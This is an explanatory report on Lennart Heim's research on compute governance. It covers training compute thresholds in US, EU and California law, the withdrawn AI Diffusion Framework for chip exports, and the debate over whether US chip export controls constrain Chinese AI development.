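# Lennart Heim's work at RAND on compute governance and chip export controls

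## Why does Lennart Heim want AI governed through computing power, and what are compute thresholds for?

Lennart Heim studies the computing power behind artificial intelligence and how governments can use it as a policy tool. He first led work on the subject at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation with roots in Oxford, according to his Lawfare author page, *Lennart Heim*. From January 2024 to December 2025 (dates from RAND's *Forecasting Like a Pro*), he was an associate information scientist at RAND, an American nonprofit that does policy research mostly for governments. He led compute research in RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center and taught at its graduate school, according to his Just Security profile, *Lennart Heim*. The Center uses RAND's operating income and philanthropic gifts to fund the work it starts itself, according to the funding note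 in RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025). One donor, Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of work on AI risk. It gave RAND $6 million, which RAND's president, Jason Matheny, allocated to the Center.

RAND's funding from Open Philanthropy has drawn criticism. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) relayed a Politico report that RAND, with substantial funding from Open Philanthropy, had helped write President Biden's October 2023 order on AI. A later letter from the Senate Commerce Committee repeated the charge and singled out Section 4, which contains the order's compute threshold. A RAND spokesperson answered that RAND had offered initial recommendations for some provisions, and RAND's *How We're Funded* describes its research as free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias regardless of sponsor. Heim joined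 RAND after Biden signed the order.

### Compute as a lever

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems, and specialised data-centre chips supply most of it. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. Chip makers also quote FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed.

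Heim's case for governing AI through computing power starts from the claim that models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. Over 13 years, developers increased the compute used in notable training runs by a factor of about 350 million, roughly doubling it every six months. Researchers describe the link between compute and ability with scaling laws, under which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow. If ability depends on compute, a government that can monitor and direct compute has some control over the most capable systems. Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues developed this argument in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They added that regulators who wait until a model is in use will struggle, because a single copy runs on relatively few chips and thieves can copy its weights, the numbers that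 training produces.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues named four properties that make compute easier to govern than data, algorithms or skilled people. One is that compute is detectable, at least in bulk. Amazon's cloud business, for example, had announced a machine with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At 10.2 kilowatts for every eight chips, it draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. A load of that size needs permits, a power supply and a very large building. They conceded that an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Inspectors also cannot tell from satellite pictures which programs the chips are running.

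Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it. The holder is often a cloud company that rents the chip out and can disconnect a customer. Two users also cannot have the same operations at the same time. Access to algorithms is harder to restrict. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Chips are also easy to count, and their makers publish how fast each one runs. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, at its full rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. An outsider can multiply that figure by the number of chips and weeks to get an upper limit on the computing power a company could have used for training, but can't make a similar calculation for talent.

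Finally, very few companies make the chips. In 2020 TSMC of Taiwan held about 90 percent of the contract market for advanced chip manufacturing. TSMC relies on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs, the processors that do most AI work. Heim regards this concentration as the least permanent of the four properties. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), he called excludability and countability "fundamental features" and the supply chain a "state of affairs" that could in theory change.

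In the same interview, Heim raised most of the objections that critics later made. He called compute "somewhat of a blunt tool" because the same hardware serves many harmless purposes, though he thought the chips that matter for advanced AI were probably under 1 percent of the total. He said that compute rules could not be enough on their own, and that some forms of monitoring could help to build a surveillance state. He also accepted that the approach might work only for a limited period, and he defended it only as a way to gain time. The interviewer, Robert Wiblin, asked when someone might be able to train a model like GPT-4 for $100,000 instead of $100 million. Heim assumed that algorithms double in efficiency every year and that a dollar buys twice the compute every two years, which gave seven to eight years. He thought it would actually take longer, because laboratories had stopped publishing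 their methods and chip memory was improving more slowly than chip speed.

### A first filter

A training compute threshold turns this reasoning into a legal test, under which a rule applies to any model trained with more than a stated number of FLOP. Heim wrote the main defence of the idea with Leonie Koessler. The paper lists his affiliation as GovAI, although he had moved to RAND by the time it appeared in 2024. There were two such thresholds at the time, 10^26 operations in Biden's order and 10^25 FLOP in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI.

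For most language models a simple approximation gives the total: 6 × parameters × training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model spends about two operations per parameter on making a prediction, and the training algorithm spends about four more on working out the correction. Meta published both figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a model it released in July 2024 with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens of training text:

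6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

That is equivalent to 200,000 A100 chips running at full speed for a week. It is almost four times the European threshold, so EU law presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure. Meta has until August 2027 to comply for this model because it was on the market before the duties began. Biden's order would not have covered it, and California's current law does not, because both start at 10^26.

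Why choose this number over something closer to danger itself? Heim and Koessler compared training compute with the alternatives, and a selection from their first-pass ranking shows the trade:

| Metric | Correlation with risk | Ease of measurement | Difficulty of circumvention | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Medium | High | High | Yes |
| Tests of a model's abilities | Medium to high | Medium | Low to medium | No |
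| Effective compute (adjusted for better algorithms) | Medium to high | Medium | Medium | No |
| Number of users | High for some risks, low for others | High | High | No |
| Risk estimates | High | Low | Medium | Yes |

Tests of a model's abilities indicate risk better than compute does, but nobody can run them before the model exists, and a developer can train a model to do badly on a known test. Compute is hard to fake because a company that uses less of it, without changing its methods, gets a weaker model. A cloud provider can also check the amount used without seeing the developer's code or data. Training costs rise with compute. At the paper's rough 2024 prices, 10^25 operations cost about $7 million and 10^26 about $70 million, so the rule exempts most startups and universities. The lower threshold is gradually losing this advantage, because the same money buys about twice the compute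 every two years.

Compute predicts a model's error, error predicts its abilities, and abilities predict risk, but each prediction is imprecise, and Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. Some very large models will be harmless and some small ones dangerous. Heim and Koessler therefore want the threshold only to require that the developer notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. Safeguards should then depend on the test results. A regulator may require some precautions at the threshold itself, such as strong security for the model's weights, as long as the developer can drop them if the model proves safe. The EU's Digital Services Act already uses a threshold this way, requiring risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the EU without assuming that each of them does harm.

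They also don't apply the filter to problems that have little to do with scale. Biased hiring tools and copyright breaches need their own rules, whatever the size of the model.

When California governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a state AI safety bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, he questioned whether regulation should depend on the cost and number of computations when the state could evaluate a system's actual risks. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied that somebody still has to decide which models to evaluate, and that thorough tests of every new model would overwhelm small companies. This is a good argument against scrapping thresholds altogether, but it doesn't support a law that uses a compute threshold without evaluating the models that cross it.

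### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, cites estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute about every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today would take 10^24 in two and a half years, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with the abilities lawmakers had in mind when they set it. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that thresholds could quickly become obsolete for similar reasons.

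One example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released that December. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP using the approximation. That is less than a tenth of the figure for Llama 3.1 405B, yet DeepSeek reported that V3 scored better on most of the tests it ran on both. Llama 3.1 405B is well above the European threshold, while V3 is well below it. The Commission can still bring a model like V3 under the stricter rules, but it would have to rely on criteria other than compute, such as the number of users.

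Heim and Koessler answer that efficiency improves gradually and helps everyone. In his 2023 interview, Heim described two effects of these improvements. An "access effect" lets more people reach an existing level of ability, while a "performance effect" lets the richest developers move further ahead by applying the same improvements to far more compute. If he is right, new abilities will still tend to appear first in the models with the most compute, and a threshold near the frontier will cover those models.

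This is convincing if the aim is early warning. It is much weaker if the aim is to keep a known dangerous ability under control, because within a few years developers will be able to train models with that ability using less compute than the threshold. Regulators could lower the threshold, but it would then also cover startups and academics who can afford the smaller training runs. Heim and Koessler acknowledge this dilemma but don't resolve it. They recommend that officials reconsider the US threshold at least every couple of months.

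### Inference that the threshold does not count

A training threshold does not count the compute used for inference, which means running a trained model to produce output. This omission mattered more after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, and they do better when they can use more compute for those steps. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, the large initial run. They noted that later stages usually added about 1 percent to the total, and they did not expect improvements at those stages to let a model "leapfrog" others with orders of magnitude more compute.

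The philosopher Toby Ord set out the problem in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). By his rule of thumb, increasing inference compute by one order of magnitude improves a model as much as increasing pre-training compute by 0.7 orders of magnitude. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, well below both thresholds, would therefore perform roughly like one trained with 10^27 FLOP if it were given 10,000 times the usual inference compute (4 × 0.7 = 2.8 orders of magnitude). Ord saw no easy fix, because a law that also counted inference would have to regulate how people use a model, whereas the threshold's appeal was that it applied to the model itself.

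Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, tested the argument with benchmark results. To score 70 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million tokens of inference, while those trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. Ruiloba Portilla reports that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference, but the two token counts differ by a factor of 14, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. With either figure, the trade-off is at least as favourable to inference as Ord's.

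The disagreement is over how far extra tokens can substitute for training compute. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores levelled off beyond some number of tokens. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times the training compute of gpt-oss-20b, scored higher at every token budget, and on a test of scientific programming it gained about five times as much from each extra token. On this evidence, a small model cannot make up a thousandfold difference in training compute by using more tokens. The gap that tokens cannot close is shrinking, though, because on most of the tests newer models can use more tokens before their scores level off. Ruiloba Portilla did the work in a fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has an interest in the question because its proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a far stricter use of thresholds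 than Heim's.

Inference inside the training process may be the bigger gap. A developer can have a reasoning model produce many worked solutions, train the next model on the best of them, and repeat. Ruiloba Portilla could not observe whether laboratories do this, but found that the cost of running a standard set of tests had fallen by a median factor of 73 a year, which makes such solutions cheap to generate. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and gets rewards for good answers, has also grown far beyond the old 1 percent. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, its own chart showed reinforcement learning taking about as much compute as pre-training, so a count of pre-training alone would have missed about half the total. The paper's advice on this point is now outdated, and the lawmakers who ignored it made the better choice.

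### Where the thresholds stand in law

President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, ending the 10^26 reporting requirement. Earlier that month, the AI Diffusion Framework had used the same threshold in a short-lived export control on the weights of advanced models.

In Europe, the 10^25 presumption has had practical force since August 2025, when the duties on general-purpose models began. The Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. The Act's recitals count compute used to generate synthetic data and to fine-tune a model, as well as compute used in pre-training. Providers can rebut the presumption with evidence that their model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can amend the number as technology changes. Both provisions fit Heim and Koessler's description of compute thresholds as a first filter.

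In September 2025, a year after the veto, Newsom signed California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers must publish information about these models and report serious safety incidents, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. The law largely lets companies choose their own safeguards. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also starts from 10^26 operations. That same month, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the American thresholds depend on such laws.

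## How was the AI Diffusion Framework meant to work, and why was it withdrawn?

The AI Diffusion Framework was a US export rule that limited how many advanced AI chips most of the world could buy. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. Earlier chip controls had covered China and a few dozen other countries. The framework required a licence for the most capable chips everywhere, then exempted some buyers and capped others according to where they were based.

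The next day, Heim published a guide to the rule, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025). It described the government's competing aims of keeping the United States and its partners ahead in AI, managing security risks, and letting other countries share the benefits. The rule tried to reconcile these aims by using compute as a "strategic leverage point". Heim also discussed the rule on the ChinaTalk podcast's *EMERGENCY EDITION* with the historian Chris Miller, the RAND consultant Jimmy Goodrich, and Dylan Patel of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

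### Three tiers and a unit of account

Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) describes the framework's three tiers of countries. Tier one was eighteen US partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, which kept almost unrestricted access to chips. Tier three was China and other countries under a US arms embargo, where the existing near-ban continued. Tier two was every other country, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Access depended on where a company was headquartered as well as where the chips were going. An Emirati firm operating in Germany did not get Germany's exemption, and a Chinese firm faced the near-ban in every country.

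The rule counted chips in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Multiplying by bit length stops a chip from looking faster merely because it works with shorter, less precise numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

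The text that BIS (2025) published set a country cap of 790 million TPP, and dividing one figure by the other gives the size of the cap in H100-equivalents:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded this to 50,000 "advanced GPUs", and some press accounts then named the wrong chip. The chip matters because the cap would have allowed about 158,000 of Nvidia's older A100s but only about 22,000 of the newer B200s. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* points out that the H200 is an H100 with more memory and the same processing performance, so naming the H200 instead of the H100 doesn't change the number.

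A buyer in a tier-two country had three ways to get chips, with these limits:

| Route | Limit in TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Licences, per country, 2025–2027 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| The same, if the government signed an agreement with Washington | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
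| The same, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

Small orders needed no licence, only a signed statement from the buyer and a report to BIS. They did not count towards the country cap, which covered only licensed chips. A parent company could not get a larger allowance by ordering through subsidiaries, because the limit applied to the ultimate owner.

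For anything larger, the buyer needed a licence or approved status. BIS would normally grant licences until the country reached its cap and refuse them afterwards. The cap was a total for the three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait for BIS to set a new one.

### Approved companies

A validated end user is a company that BIS has approved in advance to receive controlled chips under security and reporting conditions. Large data centres were meant to get their chips through this approval. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), chips for these companies did not count against the country cap.

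Only companies from the United States and the other tier-one countries could get universal status. One approval let them build almost anywhere outside tier three. They had to keep at least 75 percent of their AI computing power in tier-one countries and could put no more than 7 percent in any single country outside that group. American companies also had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American company with a million H100-equivalents could therefore place up to 500,000 abroad, with at most 250,000 in tier two and at most 70,000 in the UAE.

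National status covered one country at a time and was open to companies from tier two as well. It came with the allowance set out in the table, which grew each quarter until 2027. The status could depend on an agreement between the two governments, and the holder had to give BIS a list of its customers.

Both kinds of company had to meet demanding security conditions. Their data centres had to comply with FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for unclassified cloud data. They also needed round-the-clock guards or intrusion detection, and their server rooms could not have windows. Companies had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from China, and report their chip holdings to BIS twice a year.

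The rule also controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's 2023 order, and BIS would presumptively refuse to license their weights to any company based outside tier one. Published weights were exempt. A closed model was also exempt if its training took less compute than a developer would need to match the best published model, so the release of a stronger open model would have raised the threshold and exempted some closed models.

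An approved company needed permission to train a controlled model outside tier one, or to rent computing power to a tier-two customer to train one. It could fine-tune such a model there without permission if the fine-tuning used no more than a quarter of the computing power of the original training. The framework added no new restriction on selling inference.

### Microsoft and G42 in the UAE

The UAE was the obvious test of these arrangements. G42, its leading AI company, had a $1.5 billion deal with Microsoft, which the Biden administration had supported. Heim and three others wrote CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, for which a group of American researchers visited the country in late 2024. The UAE wants AI to make its economy less dependent on oil, and it wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing. The paper treats the UAE as a test case for dealing with other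 ambitious countries in the same position.

The need for electricity gave American companies their own reason to build in the Gulf. In a RAND report on AI's power requirements from the same month, Konstantin Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Heim projected that AI data centres worldwide would need 68 gigawatts by 2027 if chip supply kept growing exponentially. They projected that a single training run could need one gigawatt at one site by 2028 and eight gigawatts by 2030. They warned that slow permits and grid connections in the United States could push companies to build abroad, which would reduce the American lead in compute. Gulf states could offer land, energy and money quickly.

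Before the Framework, both Microsoft and G42 needed licences to bring advanced chips into the UAE. BIS had extended that requirement to much of the Middle East in October 2023 but published no ceiling, so a company could not know how many chips it would be allowed to install. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, later disclosed that licences from the Biden years had let the company build up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, which is only about 6,800 H100-equivalents.

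Under the Framework, Microsoft could have applied once for universal status, given BIS 180 days' notice of a new site, and then shipped chips to the UAE until the country held 7 percent of Microsoft's worldwide total. In an example from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), G42 could have sought national status, which would have let it acquire up to 40,000 H100-equivalents at first and 320,000 by 2027. If BIS had rejected its application, G42 would have had to share the country cap with every other Emirati buyer that lacked approved status.

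Because universal status limited each country to a percentage of a company's worldwide total, Microsoft would have needed about 4.6 million H100-equivalents worldwide to put 320,000 in the UAE. National status had a fixed allowance, so it would have let a smaller American cloud company put more chips in a single country, and BIS allowed tier-one companies to apply for it. The rule's main advantage for American companies was the number of countries they could enter with one approval.

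### What Heim doubted

Heim's RAND paper mostly explains the rule. He shared its premise, having argued for years that chips are the part of AI that governments can most easily count and withhold. He described how the rule positioned tier-one cloud companies to lead the spread of AI abroad. In the subtitle, he asked whether export controls could create an American-led AI ecosystem.

He also doubted the method, warning that as chips improve, more products cross any fixed performance threshold. The threshold for the most tightly controlled chips was 4,800 TPP, and Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card from 2022, already scored about 5,300. The country caps had a similar weakness. BIS fixed them in TPP through 2027, while the computing power that an ordinary hospital or bank might want would keep rising. BIS said it published three years of figures to give industry some predictability and would set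 later ones as conditions changed. Frequent revision would have kept the caps sensible but made it harder for companies to plan data centres years ahead.

Heim also called export control a blunt tool. Licence conditions can determine who owns a chip and where it is located, but they are a clumsy way to govern how people use it. The Framework dealt with this by attaching long lists of conditions to approved status, which made it complicated and easy for opponents to attack.

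### The dispute

Oracle attacked the rule before BIS published it. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president, wrote in December 2024 that the plan would cede most of the world's advanced AI business to China and could cost American companies their lead in cloud computing. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons* (Glueck, 2024), he compared it unfavourably with the Clipper Chip, a 1990s government scheme for phone encryption with a built-in back door. In January, he called it "wildly overbroad" in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* (Glueck, 2025). Oracle's strongest argument is that a country denied American chips will still want AI, and whoever supplies its first data centres will probably supply the next ones.

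Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, similarly complained that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming PCs and do nothing for American security. The point about gaming PCs is weak because, outside tier three, the rule exempted chips not designed or marketed for data centres. Nvidia's stronger argument was that the caps would shrink its foreign market and give customers a reason to look for another supplier.

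In *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls* (2025), SemiAnalysis agreed that the rule narrowed real loopholes, but found that it eased access for a small group of trusted American companies, naming Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In the title, it accused Microsoft of "regulatory capture". The placement limits give this objection some force, because a company with a very large amount of computing capacity in America can build a great deal abroad before it reaches 25 percent, while a smaller one that grows mainly through foreign contracts reaches it quickly. Oracle was closer to the smaller company's position, which helps explain why it objected much more loudly than its larger rivals.

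Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the rule. Its *Securing America's Compute Advantage* argued that export controls protect an American lead in compute, and recommended adjusting the tiers and spending more on enforcement. It also called for a lower limit on orders without a licence, because smugglers could divide a large purchase among companies that each stayed just below 1,700 chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also favoured amending the rule over scrapping it. Its senior fellow Janet Egan discussed the rule with Heim on a Lawfare podcast. These supporters answered Oracle well by pointing out that if Washington let chips flow freely to countries with weak controls, some would end up in China anyway.

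Much of the argument was about whether tier-two countries would turn to China. In *The AI Diffusion Framework*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Harithas (2025) judged that Huawei could not replace Nvidia in the short term, which undercuts Glueck's claim that the rule guaranteed a Chinese victory. Harithas saw the caps as an admission that the US government could not police every shipment and would instead reduce the surplus of chips that might leak. But he expected some allies to feel slighted by being placed in tier two, and thought they might move away from the United States over time, partly through open-source AI.

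Rhodium Group raised a similar worry about open models. A week after BIS published the rule, DeepSeek released R1, a capable reasoning model that anyone could download. A government that could not get enough Nvidia chips to train a leading model could still run a Chinese one on the chips it had. Rhodium also doubted that the caps would stay relevant for long, and criticised the rule for splitting the European Union's single market by putting ten of the 27 members in tier one and the rest in tier two.

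On this evidence, a quick move to Chinese chips was unlikely, but a slower loss of goodwill was a real risk. Nobody can test either forecast because the rule never operated.

### The withdrawal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the requirements. On 13 May, as President Trump began a visit to the Gulf, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. It said the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by downgrading them to "second-tier status". BIS told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to an update to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

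The administration negotiated with individual governments instead. During Trump's visit, the UAE and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. Heim calculated that it could power up to 2.5 million B200 chips, which made it larger than any other AI infrastructure project announced by then. In the Framework's units, that is about 5.7 million H100-equivalents, or nearly 18 times G42's allowance for 2027.

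Control over a total of that size depends on who owns the chips. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* considered an arrangement in which G42 owned the whole cluster and American companies had the exclusive right to rent their share. Washington might then fear that a single national project would take over all the chips on the site. The United States could withhold later export licences if the UAE broke the terms, but the UAE could also demand more control once the buildings were full. The Framework had tried to settle the question of control in advance with the 7 percent limit and fixed national allowances.

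In the first months, Washington approved far fewer chips. Smith said that Microsoft received licences in September 2025 for the equivalent of another 60,400 A100s, or about 19,000 H100-equivalents. In November, the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026). By Nvidia's 4-bit speed rating, one GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000, so each company's full allowance comes to about 133,000 H100-equivalents, or about 88,000 if the GB300 is measured at 8 bits, like the H100. The Framework would have let G42 install 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 if it had won national status, so for that year at least, Trump's licence gave G42 roughly what Biden's rule could have.

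The Framework remained in the regulations for another 18 months, which left companies unsure whether the parts that restated older BIS guidance still applied. BIS formally rescinded it on 19 November 2026. The bureau stated in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that it had never enforced the rule and was now formalising the May 2025 decision. The same document introduced new controls on remote access and on countries with a high risk of diversion.

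According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS removed the control on model weights and several of the licence exceptions. It kept an exception for chip manufacturers and worldwide US jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad with US technology. It also restored the earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include the UAE, so Microsoft and G42 need licences to bring advanced chips there, as they did before the Framework.

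## Are chip export controls working if China still builds strong AI models?

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, yet Chinese companies keep releasing strong models. DeepSeek's R1, released on 20 January 2025, was the first model to publicly match OpenAI's o1, as Ball (2025) noted in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* called the release "contrary to what export controls promised" and reported that three other Chinese labs claimed to have matched o1 around the same time. Heim thinks critics who cite such models judge the controls by the wrong result. In his view, controls do little to stop a country from training one good model, but they limit how much AI it can develop and use overall.

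### Total compute

Heim first answered the critics about a week after R1 came out, in *DeepSeek What the Headlines Miss*, written with Sihao Huang, who writes on Chinese AI policy. They accepted that DeepSeek's progress was real but thought it too early to call the controls a failure. DeepSeek had trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the October 2022 limits but which served DeepSeek about as well as H100s. The US government did not close that loophole until October 2023. Chinese companies were still running data centres from before the restrictions, with tens of thousands of chips, while American companies were building ones with hundreds of thousands. Heim and Huang expected the real test to come when Chinese companies had to upgrade or expand.

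Training V3 took only about 2,000 H800s, and export controls can hardly keep that many chips from a determined company. Serving a model to millions of people takes far more. Heim and Huang wrote that AI companies typically used 60 to 80 percent of their compute for deployment even before reasoning models increased the amount needed. Companies also use finished models to write training data for the next ones, so a shortage of chips for inference eventually slows development.

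Heim developed the argument in an April 2025 essay for ChinaTalk, which RAND republished in May as *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap*. He compared compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make an excellent flagship product, but a competitor with ten factories can spread its fixed costs over many more sales, try new product lines and reinvest the savings. Likewise, a country with less compute can devote enough to one important training run but has less left for other companies, experiments and users.

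Suppose, using invented numbers, that the United States has 77 units of compute, China has 12, and a leading model takes 3 to train. Each country can train one, but doing so uses a quarter of China's compute and leaves it with 9 units, while the United States has 74 left. The United States started with 6.4 times as much compute as China and now has 8.2 times as much for everything else.

Heim also described AI systems as "virtual employees" who do office work remotely. The number a country can employ depends on its compute, so with roughly ten times China's compute, the United States could employ ten times as many in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and AI research. He expected the benefits to compound as the extra workers raised productivity. On this view, China could match the best American model and still fall behind economically.

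DeepSeek's history gives the argument some support. The company had run a cluster of 10,000 A100s and reportedly had another of 50,000 H800s, and Heim and Huang thought it probably needed that much hardware to discover its efficient methods by trial and error. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power to get the same results, partly because they used data less efficiently. He said money had never been the problem and blamed "the embargo on high-end chips".

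If strong Chinese models are compatible with working controls, however, supporters need another way to tell whether the controls work. Heim's essay suggests looking at how many companies reach the frontier, how many models they can train at once, and how widely they can offer them. The early evidence on the number of companies was awkward for him, because CSIS counted four Chinese labs that claimed to have reached o1's level within weeks of each other. The evidence on chip supply was more favorable to him, as CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) reported a year later that Chinese AI companies themselves called the chip shortage their critical bottleneck.

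Heim and Huang also accepted that the controls limit some dangers much less than others. A chip shortage could hold back mass surveillance, which needs a great deal of inference, but it would hardly affect someone who needs only one copy of a capable model. Heim and Huang therefore wanted governments to use the time that controls gained to prepare for harmful uses of AI.

### Checking Heim's figures

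Heim writes that the United States has "roughly 10 times" as much compute as China, but the chart in his essay shows 77 percent of the total for the United States and 12 percent for China, a ratio of 6.4. CNAS used figures from the research group Epoch AI for the same period, early 2025, which put the United States at 74.4 percent and all countries other than the United States and China at 11.5 percent. That leaves 14.1 percent for China, a ratio of 5.3. Heim's "10x" is too high by both measures, and the US virtual workforce would be five or six times China's if each worker needed the same compute. Chinese developers could shrink the gap further by making their models need less compute to run.

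His comparison of individual chips holds up better. He estimated that China might need 300,000 of Huawei's leading chip, the Ascend 910C, to match 100,000 of Nvidia's B200. *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* gives the 910C a TPP of 12,032, which is about a third of the B200's roughly 36,000. In practice, China would probably need more than 300,000. Heim pointed out that larger clusters use more energy and are harder to coordinate, and that Huawei had nothing to match Nvidia's networking and software.

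Neither comparison shows how much of the American lead comes from export controls. American technology companies spend far more on data centres than Chinese ones do, and would have had more chips anyway. Heim wrote that the controls had "substantially slowed" China but did not estimate by how much. IFP came closer in December 2025, when it forecast that unrestricted sales of Nvidia's H200 would shrink the American compute advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and on how widely developers adopted a 4-bit number format that speeds up newer chips. The range is wide, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, but even the upper figure implies that the controls were preserving a larger lead than the United States would otherwise have had.

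### Did Chinese models catch up?

Heim predicted in April 2025 that China would "likely match" American models that year. DeepSeek's R1 had already matched OpenAI's o1 four months after o1's release, but American companies had newer models by then. Heim and Huang had warned that OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best systems private, so public comparisons made China look closer to the United States than it was.

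In January 2026, CNAS still described compute as the main advantage of American AI over Chinese AI. It warned that large H200 sales would let China train models as good as the American frontier or better, which implies that it did not think China had already caught up. The forecast was right about how quickly Chinese labs could reproduce a given American model, but it overestimated China if it meant lasting parity. Heim's larger argument holds under either reading because he expected compute to matter most in deployment.

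### The H20

With the H20, Washington had to decide whether to limit deployment at all. Nvidia designed the chip after BIS tightened its rules in October 2023 and began selling it in China in early 2024. The rules limited arithmetic performance but not memory speed. On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, recorded in August 2025, Heim explained that the H20 was about seven times weaker than the H100 in arithmetic but had faster memory. The H20 had six stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip's processor, while the H100 had five. It could move about 4 terabytes of data per second, compared with 3.2 for the Ascend 910C.

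Memory speed matters for inference because the chip has to read the model's parameters again for each new token. For a model with 40 billion one-byte parameters, that means reading 40 gigabytes per token, so an H20 serving one user can produce at most 100 tokens a second and a 910C at most 80. The H20's arithmetic speed would allow about 3,500, so its limited arithmetic speed hardly matters in this case. Cloud companies use each reading to serve many users at once, which makes arithmetic more important, but memory often remains the limit. Reasoning models write many more tokens per answer, which made the H20 more valuable after Nvidia had designed it.

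The Trump administration stopped H20 sales in April 2025 by writing directly to the manufacturers, which was faster than issuing a rule. It reversed the decision in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15 percent of the revenue. He called the chip "obsolete" and said Huawei already made something similar. Heim, who had considered the April ban a big success, disputed both claims.

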